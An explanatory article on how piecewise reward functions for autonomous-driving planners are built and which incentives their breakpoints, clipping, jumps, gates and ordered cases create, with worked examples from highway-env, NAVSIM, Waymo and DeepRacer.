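# Piecewise reward functions for autonomous driving planners: how they are built and what incentives they create

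## What a piecewise reward is and how a driving planner uses it

A piecewise reward function scores driving with different formulas in different circumstances. For example, it might use one formula below the speed limit and another above it, or apply a fixed penalty once the car has crashed. A self-driving system's planner, which chooses the vehicle's next action or its trajectory over the next few seconds, can use this score to compare its options.

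Suppose a car is doing 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) in the rightmost lane of a four-lane highway. A car ahead is doing 22 m/s, and the lane to the left is free. The planner can brake and follow, change lanes and keep its speed, or carry on and hit the car in front. The small open-source simulator highway-env scores these options using three weights, listed on Farama's documentation page *Highway*: up to 0.4 for speed, rising linearly between 20 and 30 m/s; up to 0.1 for keeping to the right; and −1 for a crash. If the car is still at full speed when it crashes, one second of each option scores as follows.

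| Option | Speed | Lane | Crash | Total | Rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes, keep 28 m/s | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Brake to 22 m/s and follow | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Keep 28 m/s and hit the car | 0.32 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.58 | 0.28 |

Changing lanes ranks first, following second and the crash last. The weights produce this order without an explicit rule about overtaking slow cars. If the lane weight were above 0.72 instead of 0.1, following would rank first.

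### From rewards to returns

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, has standard terms for these ideas. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the lanes, and the other vehicles. An *action* is something the planner can do in that state. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the planner observes to an action. The *reward* is the number the reward function assigns to each step.

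Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and trained a policy in it to control steering, throttle and brake. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms, which rewarded speed and distance covered towards the goal and penalised collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane. An episode ended when the car reached the goal, hit something or ran out of time.

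What training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The effect of a given $\gamma$ over time depends on the length of a step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten seconds away keeps 90% of its value if the planner acts once a second, and 37% if it acts ten times a second. A discount factor is therefore hard to interpret without the time step, and papers often omit one of the two. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined ten papers closely and found only one that fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. They treat discounting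 as an aid to the learning algorithm, and compare whole drives by the undiscounted sum of rewards.

The return can differ considerably from the single reward. In highway-env, an episode lasts 40 seconds, with one decision per second, unless a crash ends it early. With the rescaled rewards and no discounting, the return is 37.0 for 40 seconds in the faster lane and 31.5 for 40 seconds behind the slow car. A crash in the first second gives a return of 0.28, mostly because the car misses the rewards for the remaining 39 seconds. Ending the episode early lowers the return only because the rescaled rewards are never negative. If they could be negative, crashing early could give a higher return than driving on, which Farama's *Rewards* gives as the reason for forbidding negative rewards.

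In motion planning and control theory, the planner minimises a *cost*, which is the reward with its sign reversed. In utility theory, the return is called a *utility*.

### Training on a sum, scoring a whole trajectory

Planners use reward functions in two ways. The first is in training, where the function assigns a reward at every time step and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The trained policy then drives the car without using the reward function.

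In the other use, the planner generates candidate trajectories, computes one score for each and follows the best one. Classical planners have long worked this way, searching for the trajectory with the lowest cost. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards learning-based planning* that it is difficult to write a cost function by hand that produces human-like driving. Their benchmark, nuPlan, has 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities and a simulator that plays out a planner's choices and scores them.

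The NAVSIM benchmark, introduced in *NAVSIM* (2024), is an especially clear example of whole-trajectory scoring. The planner receives one moment of real sensor data, commits to a four-second trajectory and gets a single score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). PDMS combines gates (factors that can cut the whole score) with a weighted average. It is named after a rule-based planner that ranks its own candidate trajectories with the same function, so the same formula is used to choose trajectories and to grade them.

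The same reward function can rank options differently when used as a score than when used as a return, partly because a score covers a shorter window. Suppose the lane change in the example ends in a crash in the sixth second. Over the first four seconds, the lane change collects 3.7 and following collects 3.1, so a four-second score ranks the lane change higher. Over the full episode, the lane change has 4.9 when the crash ends the episode and following has 31.5, so the return ranks following higher.

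It also matters whether the function scores each step or the whole trajectory. In highway-env, a car gets 0 for each second it spends off the road, so one second on the verge loses it one second's reward out of forty. In NAVSIM, a trajectory that leaves the drivable area gets 0 overall. Scoring the whole trajectory can also be more lenient, as with time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit something if it held its speed and heading. NAVSIM sets this subscore to 0 if the time falls below a threshold at any step. One tight moment and two seconds of tailgating therefore get the same subscore, and the tailgating car scores higher overall if it gets further along the route. A sum over steps would penalize the tailgater for every step below the threshold.

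In training, the policy chooses a new action after every step, and in many simulators the other cars react to it. In NAVSIM, the planner's trajectory stays fixed for four seconds while the other cars follow their recorded paths. *BLUE* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, lists long-term interaction and the build-up of errors among the things NAVSIM cannot capture.

It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. *NAVSIM* compared PDMS with results from nuPlan's simulator, in which the planner can revise its plan as it drives, on 396 scenarios. PDMS matched those results much better than the older measure, which is how far a trajectory deviates from the human driver's. But the older measure was a weak baseline, because earlier work had already found little relation between it and performance in simulation.

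Some recent work, such as *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), combines the two uses. It trains on stretches of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre at any point, the whole stretch gets −5. Otherwise it gets the discounted sum of its step rewards. A collision in the last step therefore cancels the reward for all earlier progress, whereas an ordinary sum with a penalty at the end would still count that progress.

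### Three ways to divide a reward

The simplest division splits the range of a single quantity. Farama's code for highway-env does this with speed $v$, in m/s:

$$r_{\text{speed}}(v) = \begin{cases} 0, & v < 20 \\ (v-20)/10, & 20 \le v \le 30 \\ 1, & v > 30 \end{cases}$$

Each range together with its formula is a *segment*, and 20 and 30 are the *breakpoints*. The reward is constant in the *flat regions* below 20 and above 30, so the planner has no reason to choose one speed over another within either region. If the slow car is driving at 12 m/s and the free lane would allow 18, both options get zero reward for speed, and the small bonus for the right-hand lane keeps the planner from overtaking.

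A reward can also switch formula according to what has happened. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) an accident replaces everything else:

$$r = \begin{cases} -10, & \text{accident} \\ \text{weighted average of speed, lane and steering terms}, & \text{no accident} \end{cases}$$

A crash penalty that is added to the other reward terms works differently from one that replaces them. highway-env adds its −1, so in the right lane a crash at 28 m/s totals −0.58 and a crash at 20 m/s totals −0.90. The faster crash scores better, which almost certainly wasn't intended. With replacement the two crashes tie, which is not ideal either. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, object that a fixed penalty treats a slow bump like a fast collision with a pedestrian, and they describe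 a penalty that grows with the square of the speed.

Some piecewise rewards replace only one term. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps one term in all situations and replaces the speed term with a collision term when a collision occurs. Conditions other than accidents can also determine which formula applies. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the passenger's request selects among formulas for fast driving, comfortable driving and an emergency stop.

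The remaining device is a *gate*, a factor $g$ that multiplies the rest of the reward:

$$R = g \times r, \qquad 0 \le g \le 1$$

In highway-env, $g$ is 1 on the road and 0 off it. A gate with only those two values is equivalent to a two-case reward whose second case is zero. A gate value between 0 and 1 takes more from a high score than from a low one. For example, NAVSIM halves the score for hitting a static object, so a trajectory that would otherwise score 0.9 loses 0.45, while one that would score 0.2 loses 0.1. A fixed penalty would subtract the same amount from both. *Beyond Policy Support* keeps its factors at 0.1 or higher, so poor driving shrinks the reward for progress without cancelling it.

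Many published rewards look like ordinary sums but are piecewise. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds nine terms at each step, including terms for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, and terms like these change value when the event occurs. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds three terms for distance, speed and lane position to a fourth that has separate values for finishing the route, crashing and driving off the road.

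The literature has no settled name for these functions. Abouelazm and colleagues call them "conditional" rewards, or a "switching mechanism" when the whole formula changes with the situation. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses "hierarchical reward". The factors that act as gates are called "multipliers" in nuPlan and "penalties" in NAVSIM, although elsewhere a penalty is usually something subtracted. Many papers print the formula with its cases without naming it, so a search for "piecewise reward" will miss much of the relevant work.

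### What the terms measure

Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms of driving rewards into four groups:

- Safety covers collisions and the risk of them, such as a short time to collision.
- Progress covers distance travelled, speed and arrival at the goal.
- Comfort covers hard acceleration, abrupt steering and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes.
- Traffic rules cover speed limits, right of way and staying in the lane.

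They found no industry standard for any of the groups that a designer could turn directly into a reward, and they cite nine publications that leave out comfort. Safety and progress also conflict, because a parked car takes on risk as soon as it moves.

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, and found that collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre were among the most common reward terms. They list about 70 papers for collisions, about 60 for speed control, just under 40 for lane deviation and four for jerk. The collision term is *sparse*, meaning it is zero at almost every step, while the speed and lane terms are *dense* and give the learning algorithm feedback at every step.

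The two reviews group reward terms differently. Delavari and colleagues put lane deviation and penalties for speeding under safety, while Abouelazm and colleagues count lane keeping and speed limits as traffic rules. A claim that a reward "covers safety" is therefore hard to assess without looking at its terms.

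## Dividing one quantity into segments: speed, distance and lane position

Many terms in a driving reward convert one measured quantity, such as speed or the gap to the next car, into a number. The shape of that conversion determines which trade-offs the planner will make. Where the reward slopes, the steepness sets how much the planner will give up in other terms for each unit of the quantity. For example, if the reward rises by 0.1 for every extra metre per second, the planner will accept a loss of up to 0.1 elsewhere in the score to drive 1 m/s faster. Where the reward is flat, changing the quantity has no effect on it, so other terms determine what the planner does. At a jump, a tiny change in the quantity causes a large change in reward. Where the reward is clipped at a minimum, further harm adds no penalty.

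### A speed reward for a 15 m/s limit

Suppose the speed limit is 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a designer writes the following reward for speed $v$:

$$r(v) = \begin{cases} v/12, & 0 \le v \le 12 \\ 1, & 12 < v \le 15 \\ 1 - 0.4\,(v - 15), & 15 < v \le 20 \\ -1, & v > 20 \end{cases}$$

Below 12 m/s, each extra metre per second adds about 0.08 to the reward. Between 15 and 20 m/s, each one reduces it by 0.4, nearly five times as much. A car therefore receives the same reward at 16 m/s as at 7.2 m/s (0.6), and the same at 17.5 m/s as when parked (0). The two slopes make these speeds equivalent, though the designer may never have intended that.

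Because the reward falls gradually above 15 m/s, the planner will exceed the limit when doing so raises its total reward. If speeding up slightly would avoid an abrupt manoeuvre that lowers the comfort term by 0.2, the planner will exceed the limit by up to 0.5 m/s.

In the flat region between 12 and 15 m/s, even a very small term elsewhere in the reward function can determine the speed. A slight reward for saving energy would put the car at 12 m/s, and a slight reward for distance covered would put it at 15. Without any such term, training can leave the car anywhere in the range.

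The clipped end is the most questionable part of this design. The reward at 25 m/s is −1, the same as at 20 m/s, but would be −3 without clipping. Suppose the car enters this road at 25 m/s and the planner scores four-second trajectories. Braking gently at 1 m/s² only slows the car to 21 m/s, so it gets the same score as holding speed. If the reward also includes a small penalty for braking, holding 25 m/s scores higher. Braking improves the speed reward only if it brings the car below 20 m/s within the four seconds. This is less of a problem for a policy trained on the return, which includes the higher rewards that come once the car has slowed down.

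Clipping is still useful because, as Farama explains, rewards must be bounded, and scaling them to a fixed range has helped deep reinforcement learning in practice. An unbounded penalty can also outweigh every other term. A designer can keep the reward bounded without making it flat at high speeds by using a gentler slope, such as −0.05 per m/s above 20 m/s, since the car's top speed limits the penalty.

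### How a jump creates a margin

Now suppose the designer wants a firmer limit and writes:

$$r(v) = \begin{cases} v/15, & 0 \le v \le 15 \\ -1, & v > 15 \end{cases}$$

A car that could hold its speed perfectly would do best at exactly 15 m/s. Real cars drift around the speed they aim for. If the actual speed is spread evenly over 1 m/s on either side of the target, the two designs give these average rewards:

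| Speed aimed for (m/s) | Slope above the limit | Jump at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 14.5 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| 16 | 0.60 | −1.00 |

With the jump, the best speed to aim for is 14 m/s. Up to that target, the car never exceeds the limit, and aiming faster raises the reward slightly. Above it, each extra 0.1 m/s replaces 5% of the time at about 13 m/s, where the reward is 0.87, with 5% of the time above the limit, where the reward is −1. The jump therefore creates a safety margin as wide as the error. With the slope, aiming at the limit reduces the reward by only 0.1.

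The size of the penalty has a limited effect on the best target speed. In this example the error never exceeds 1 m/s, so any reward below 0.87 for speeding, even −100, puts the best target at 14 m/s. If the error instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, larger errors are rare but possible, and a harsher penalty widens the margin, from about 1.3 m/s with a penalty of −1 to about 1.6 m/s with a penalty of −10.

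The margin also depends on the planner accounting for the error. A policy trained in a simulator with realistic speed errors will incur the penalty and learn to aim for a speed below the limit. A planner that ranks candidate trajectories by their intended speed will choose exactly 15 m/s, and the real car will be over the limit half the time.

### Published speed terms

Farama's documentation for highway-env defines the general speed term as a straight line between the car's minimum and maximum speeds. The car can't go outside that range, so the formula has no breakpoints. The code replaces the car's limits with a configurable range and clips the result, which creates the breakpoints at 20 and 30 m/s. It also counts only speed along the road, so a car driving 28 m/s at an angle of 30° to a straight highway is rewarded as if it were going about 24 m/s.

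*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* uses a more elaborate term with a target of 15 m/s:

$$r_v = \begin{cases} 0, & v \le 5 \\ \frac{2}{75}v - \frac{2}{15}, & 5 < v \le 12.5 \\ \frac{8}{25}v - \frac{19}{5}, & 12.5 < v \le 15 \\ e^{-(v-15)^2}, & v > 15 \end{cases}$$

The segments meet without jumps, with rewards of 0 at 5 m/s, 0.2 at 12.5 m/s and 1 at 15 m/s. The slope becomes twelve times steeper at 12.5 m/s, which is also the desired cruising speed of the surrounding traffic in that experiment. The task is to escape from behind two slow vehicles, and one way is to drop back, change lanes behind them and then accelerate. Slowing from 10 to 8 m/s lowers the reward by only about 0.05, while speeding up from 12.5 to 15 m/s raises it by 0.8. The temporary loss is therefore small compared with the eventual gain, although the paper does not give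 this as the reason for the function's shape.

Above 15 m/s the reward falls quickly, to 0.37 at 16 m/s and 0.02 at 17, about what the car would get at 5.7 m/s. It never becomes negative, and beyond about 18 m/s it is effectively flat near zero. The paper describes the term as penalising excessive speed, but a speeding car never gets less from it than a stationary car does. A stationary car may fare worse overall, because the −10 accident penalty also covers dangerous stops.

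Some speed terms have no breakpoint where one would expect it. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* describes its speed term as encouraging an appropriate speed, but the formula is proportional to speed, with 80 km/h as the reference, so driving faster always scores higher. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) aim to reward higher speeds within the legal limit. Their printed term is 1.5 times the ratio of speed to the limit, with no cap, so driving 10% over the limit earns 10% more than driving at the limit.

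### Distance to other cars and to the road edge

With a jump, the safety margin depends on how accurately the car drives. A designer can instead write the margin into the formula. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo, in a reward that they combined with imitation of human drivers. They trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, and the reward had only two terms:

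$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\; 0)$$

$$R_{\text{off-road}} = \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

$d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road and positive once it is off. The 1 in each formula is an adjustable offset that starts the penalty one metre before the car touches another vehicle or reaches the edge.

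The collision term is zero at any gap above 1 m and falls steadily below that, to −0.4 at 0.6 m and −1 at contact. The formula has no explicit lower limit, but the distance between the closest points of two vehicles cannot be negative. Taken literally, then, the formula gives a scrape and a deep impact the same penalty of −1. The off-road term starts when the car is one metre inside the edge and reaches −1 at the edge. It is clipped at −2 one metre beyond the edge, so a car five metres off the road gets the same penalty as a car one metre off.

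That clip makes the reward flat when the car is several metres off the road, where the planner may need a slope to guide it back. Lu and colleagues designed their method so that the policy follows human examples in familiar situations and relies mainly on the reward in unfamiliar ones. Human drivers rarely leave the road, so being several metres off it is an unfamiliar situation. The policy can still learn to return because the rewards on the road are better, but those rewards have little effect if they are far in the future. The discount factor is 0.92, so if one step is one frame of the 15 Hz driving data, a reward one second ahead keeps 29% of its value and one three seconds ahead keeps 2%.

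Both terms are constant over most of the road, and a parked car with enough space around it gets the maximum reward of zero. The incentive to drive therefore has to come from imitation. When Lu and colleagues trained a policy on the reward alone, it covered only 71% to 78% of the distance that the human drivers did.

The offset makes the margin explicit but soft, since the planner will accept a gap of 0.6 m if that gains more than 0.4 in reward elsewhere. In tests on a smaller dataset, Lu and colleagues found that small offsets improved overall performance. This gives some support to starting a penalty before the harm occurs, but it doesn't settle how early to start. The right distance surely depends on speed, because one metre is plenty beside a parked car at walking pace but far too little behind a car on a highway.

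A penalty based on *time headway*, the gap divided by the speed of the following car, adjusts for this. Hu and colleagues use an exponential curve with no breakpoint for both the car in front and the car behind. They describe it as a negative exponential, but the printed formula lacks the minus sign and would penalise a large gap more than a small one. With the sign restored, the penalty for the car in front is $0.5e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the headway in seconds. The penalty is 0.30 at half a second, 0.18 at one second and 0.07 at two. It keeps falling as the planner drops further back, so other terms have to stop the planner from leaving too large a gap.

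highway-env does not reward distance to the car ahead at all. Farama argues that keeping a safe distance should emerge from the collision penalty, since the car in front could brake at any time. This is the same reasoning as for the margin below the speed limit. A jump in reward, combined with uncertainty about what will happen, gives the planner a reason to stay back. It works only if cars in the simulator do sometimes brake unexpectedly.

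### Comfort thresholds

Passengers barely notice small changes in acceleration, so comfort terms often ignore jerk below some threshold. Hu and colleagues set theirs at 2 m/s³:

$$\zeta_{\text{jerk}} = \begin{cases} j, & |j| \ge 2 \\ 0, & |j| < 2 \end{cases}$$

They multiply this by −0.05 before adding it to the reward. A jerk of 1.9 m/s³ therefore leaves the reward unchanged, while a jerk of 2 m/s³ lowers it by 0.1, because the penalty applies to all of the jerk once it reaches the threshold. If the penalty applied only to the excess, $|j| - 2$, it would start from zero, as Waymo's distance penalties do. A jerk of 2.1 m/s³ would then lower the reward by 0.005 instead of 0.105.

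The jump gives the planner a stronger reason to stay below the threshold, but no reason to drive more smoothly than that. Driving at the speed limit adds 1.5 to the same reward, so the jump of 0.1 is equivalent to about 7% of the speed limit. The term for the angle of the front wheels has the same form, with a threshold of 0.30 radians (17°) and a weight of −2. Its jump is 0.6, equivalent to 40% of the speed limit, which makes this threshold close to a prohibition in ordinary driving, while the first is only a mild preference.

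Another likely slip in the printed formulas is that they test the absolute value of the jerk or angle but then use the signed value. With a negative weight, a jerk of −3 m/s³, as when the driver suddenly brakes, would earn a bonus of 0.15, and a sharp turn would be rewarded in one direction but penalized in the other. Hu and colleagues describe both terms as penalties, so their code may well use absolute values, which anyone copying the formulas would need to add.

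### Position in the lane

Designers have used steps, straight lines and smooth curves to reward a car for staying near the middle of its lane. The stepped version is clearest in DeepRacer, a race car that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers in physical and simulated form for teaching reinforcement learning. A sample function in AWS's *Create a model* gives a reward of 1 when the car's distance from the centre line is at most 10% of the track width, 0.5 up to 25%, 0.1 up to 50%, and 0.001 beyond that.

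MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, uses a straight line. It multiplies the reward for forward progress by a factor that falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane edge, and stays at 0 beyond. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* trains in the same simulator but subtracts a penalty equal to the offset divided by the lane width, without a breakpoint. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* uses the smooth curve $e^{-1.5d^2}$, where $d$ is the offset in metres. Applied to a lane 4 m wide, the four formulas give these values:

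| Offset from centre | DeepRacer steps | MetaDrive factor | Smooth curve | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 m | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.15 |
| 1.2 m | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.30 |
| 1.9 m | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.48 |

The stepped reward is the same at 1.2 m as at 1.9 m, so the planner gains nothing by correcting a drift towards the edge until the car is within 1 m of the centre. Small corrections inside the innermost band, which is 0.8 m wide in this example, also earn nothing. The smooth curve gives little incentive to correct small errors either, because it is nearly flat at the top, and an offset of 0.1 m lowers the reward by only 1.5%. With the straight lines, the reward rises as much over the last 10 cm to the centre as over any other 10 cm.

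MetaDrive's factor multiplies the reward for moving forward, so a stationary car loses no reward for being off centre. The linear penalty reduces an off-centre car's reward at every step, even when the car is stationary.

How strongly the planner holds the lane centre depends on the weight of the lane term as well as its shape. In *Bootstrapping*, the lane term has a weight of 0.05 and the speed term 1.5. On the steep part of the speed curve, moving from the lane edge to the centre adds only as much reward as driving about 0.1 m/s faster. The planner will therefore readily leave the centre to pass a slow car, which suits an overtaking task.

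AWS also provides a version with only two levels. The car gets 1 as long as its wheels are on the track and its centre is at least 5 cm from the border, and 0.001 otherwise. The policy can therefore learn its own route around the track, which matters in a race because the fastest line through a bend rarely follows the centre. AWS warns that this version probably takes longer to train. The bands around the centre line provide more guidance, but towards a slower route.

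Another of AWS's sample functions sets an obstacle penalty by bands of distance and applies it only when the obstacle is on the same side of the track as the car. An object 0.4 m away on that side cuts the avoidance term from 1 to 0.2. Without the same-side condition, the car would lose reward every time it passed an obstacle.

### What steps and smooth curves give the learner

Reinforcement learning does not generally need to calculate the slope of the reward function. The policy tries different actions, and the algorithm reinforces those that led to higher returns, so the actions it tries need to produce different rewards.

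Suppose a DeepRacer car on a 4 m wide track is 1.6 m from the centre, and random variation in its steering moves it by up to 0.2 m either way. The stepped reward is 0.1 at all of these positions, so it provides no signal about which way to steer. MetaDrive's factor rises from 0.1 to 0.3 towards the centre over the same range, so moving inwards clearly earns more. The smooth curve also rises towards the centre, but only from about 0.01 to 0.05, a difference that noise could easily hide. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough to guide learning far from the target. A linear reward works better there, at least until it is clipped.

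The shape of the reward near the target also matters. For the parking task in highway-env, Farama uses a weighted *p-norm*, a generalised measure of distance, to get a narrower peak of reward at the goal. The penalty is this norm raised to the power $p$. With a single quantity of weight 1 and $p = 0.5$, for example, the penalty is the square root of the error. Reducing an error from 0.04 to 0.01 then gains 0.1, while reducing it from 1 to 0.97 gains only about 0.015. The learner therefore has the most to gain from the final adjustments, for which a bell-shaped curve gives little extra reward.

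In the clearest experimental comparison, Lu and colleagues trained one policy with the sloped penalties and another with a binary reward of −1 for a collision or for leaving the road and 0 otherwise. The policy trained with sloped penalties had fewer collisions and road departures. Their short discount horizon probably made the binary reward especially weak, because a penalty at the moment of impact has little effect on decisions made a few seconds earlier. The sloped penalties also start a metre before the harm, while the binary penalty starts at the harm, so some of the improvement may come from the earlier start rather than the slope.

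A jump can also cause problems for algorithms that estimate a *Q-function*, the return expected from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. These algorithms usually make the estimate with a neural network, which tends to give similar values for similar situations. Near a jump, two almost identical situations can have very different rewards, so the network may smooth over the jump or take longer to converge.

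In *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022) trained a safety controller in CARLA that overrides an ordinary driving system in dangerous situations, such as when another car cuts in. To discourage unnecessary interventions, they considered a constant penalty whenever the controller was active, but found that this made the reward discontinuous and affected the convergence of the Q-function. They concluded that a smoother penalty was needed, but set the term to zero in their experiments.

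This is weak evidence against jumps in general. Jha and colleagues report no comparison of results with and without the penalty, and they trained on 100 episodes of a single scenario. Their explanation is also a little puzzling, because the penalty depended only on which of two actions the controller chose, and the network had a separate output for each action. The immediate penalty should therefore have been easy to fit. Predicting how often the controller would have to intervene later may have been harder.

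Uncertainty often smooths the effect of a jump in the reward. In the speed example, the reward drops from 1 to −1 at a single point, but the average reward falls gradually as the target speed rises from 14 to 16 m/s, because the car's actual speed varies. The Q-function also averages over possible futures, so a jump in the reward does not always produce a jump in the Q-function.

A designer can also remove the discontinuity by replacing the jump with a narrow ramp. If the reward in the speed example falls in a straight line from 1 at 15 m/s to −1 at 15.5 m/s, the best speed to aim for is 14.03 m/s, compared with 14 m/s for the jump, so the ramp keeps almost the whole margin.

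## Combining safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort in one score

A planner that compares whole manoeuvres needs a single score for each, so the designer has to combine the terms for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort. How the designer combines them determines which term takes priority when they conflict.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the planner has three candidate trajectories. A stops behind the obstacle and makes little progress, 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. B crosses a solid line to drive around it and makes 0.9. C stays in the lane and hits the obstacle, but still gets 1.0 for progress because that term measures only distance. A designer could score them in four ways:

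- A weighted sum takes the progress and subtracts 1 for a collision and 0.5 for crossing the line.
- Ordered cases give −10 for a collision, −1 for crossing the line without a collision, and the progress if neither happens.
- Rule weights add 4 to the progress for avoiding a collision and 2 for not crossing the line.
- Gates multiply the progress by 0 for a collision and by 0.5 for crossing the line.

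| Trajectory | Weighted sum | Ordered cases | Rule weights | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stops | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| B: crosses the line | 0.4 | −1 | 4.9 | 0.45 |
| C: collides | 0 | −10 | 3.0 | 0 |

Every method ranks C last. The sum and the gates rank B first, while the cases and the rule weights rank A first. Neither order is right in every situation. Most drivers would cross the line to pass a broken-down lorry on an empty road, but would wait behind a car that had stopped for a pedestrian.

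### Weighted sums

A weighted sum fixes how much gain in one term offsets a given loss in another. In the example, crossing the line raises the total score whenever it adds more than 0.5 to progress. A line penalty above 0.7 would put A first.

Each weight has to be set relative to all the others. Suppose the designer adds a comfort term that subtracts up to 0.5 for hard braking. If A has to brake hard, its score falls to −0.3, while C, which never brakes, stays at 0. The crash now scores higher than the emergency stop, although the collision penalty hasn't changed. To rule this out, the designer has to make the collision penalty larger than the combined effect the other terms could have, and check this again after adding a term.

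Weighted sums are still in use. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train a policy with a weighted-sum reward in a simulator where copies of the policy drive all the cars. They draw random weights for each car at the start of an episode and give them to the policy as an input, so a single policy learns to drive both cautiously and aggressively. A car with a line penalty of 0.3 would pass the obstacle in the example, and one with a penalty of 0.9 would wait. Developers can then change the weights without retraining the policy, but someone still has to choose which weights to use on the road.

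### Ordered cases

With ordered cases, only the most serious event counts. Wolf, Kurzer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy this way to choose highway manoeuvres such as accelerating or changing lanes:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{collision}}, & \text{the car has collided} \\ R_{\text{rules}}, & \text{the car is breaking a traffic rule} \\ R_{\text{driving style}}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

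The middle case adds up terms for German traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance, keeping right and not overtaking on the right. The last case rewards the car for driving at its desired speed and avoiding unnecessary manoeuvres. A collision or an attempt to change into a nonexistent lane ends the episode.

Wolf and colleagues chose this structure so that a good speed could not reduce the penalty for a crash. They also expected it to make learning easier, because the reward in a serious situation doesn't vary with less important terms. In 100 test runs per scenario, the highway policy collided in 2% of runs and a separate merging policy in 1%. A policy trained on both scenarios collided in 2% of highway runs and 4% of merging runs. These results show that ordered cases can work. They don't show whether ordered cases work better than a weighted sum, because Wolf and colleagues did not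 train a policy on one for comparison.

Separate cases create the intended ranking only if their values are in the right order. If crossing the line scored 0.3 instead of −1, B would rank above A. Each case also discards the terms below it, so the planner cannot distinguish a line crossing that makes 0.9 of progress from one that makes 0.1, since both score −1.

The ranking also applies only to whatever the function scores at once, which in training is usually a single step. Suppose B spends two steps over the line at −1 each and then ten steps making progress at 0.9 each, for a total of 7. If A gets 0.2 in each of the twelve steps, its total is 2.4. B has the higher return despite breaking a traffic rule, even though traffic rules take priority over progress in every step.

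*Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* uses a looser version. Its planner simulates many sequences of actions and scores the state in which each one ends:

$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha r_{\text{field}} - \beta D/n, & \text{the car collides after } n \text{ steps} \\ \alpha r_{\text{field}} + c\, r_{\text{speed}}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$D$ is a positive constant, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ are weights. The field term becomes more negative as other vehicles get too close. The speed term is always positive and peaks at the desired speed.

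Dividing by $n$ makes the penalty for a collision eight steps ahead an eighth of the penalty for one in the next step. The paper's reason is that later collisions are less likely to happen in practice. This is plausible, since the simulation assumes that other vehicles hold their speed, when in reality they would often react. But the discount also weakens the ordering, because a collision-free state with a bad enough field term could score lower than a distant collision. The constants have to be large enough to prevent this.

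### Weights that preserve a ranking of rules

Ordered cases score a trajectory only by its worst violation. A finer ranking would also depend on which of the remaining rules the trajectory satisfies. With three rules in order of importance, a trajectory that satisfies only the first would rank above one that satisfies only the second and third, but below one that satisfies the first and third.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, showed how to turn such a ranking into a single reward. For each of $N$ rules, numbered from the most important, they compute a *robustness* $\rho_i$, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule with room to spare and negative if it breaks the rule. The reward is

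$$R(\rho) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a^{N-i+1}\, \text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N} \right)$$

where $\text{step}(\rho_i)$ is 0 for negative values and 1 otherwise. Satisfying the least important rule earns $a$, satisfying the next one up earns $a^2$, and so on. The second part of the formula is the average robustness, which breaks ties between trajectories that satisfy the same rules.

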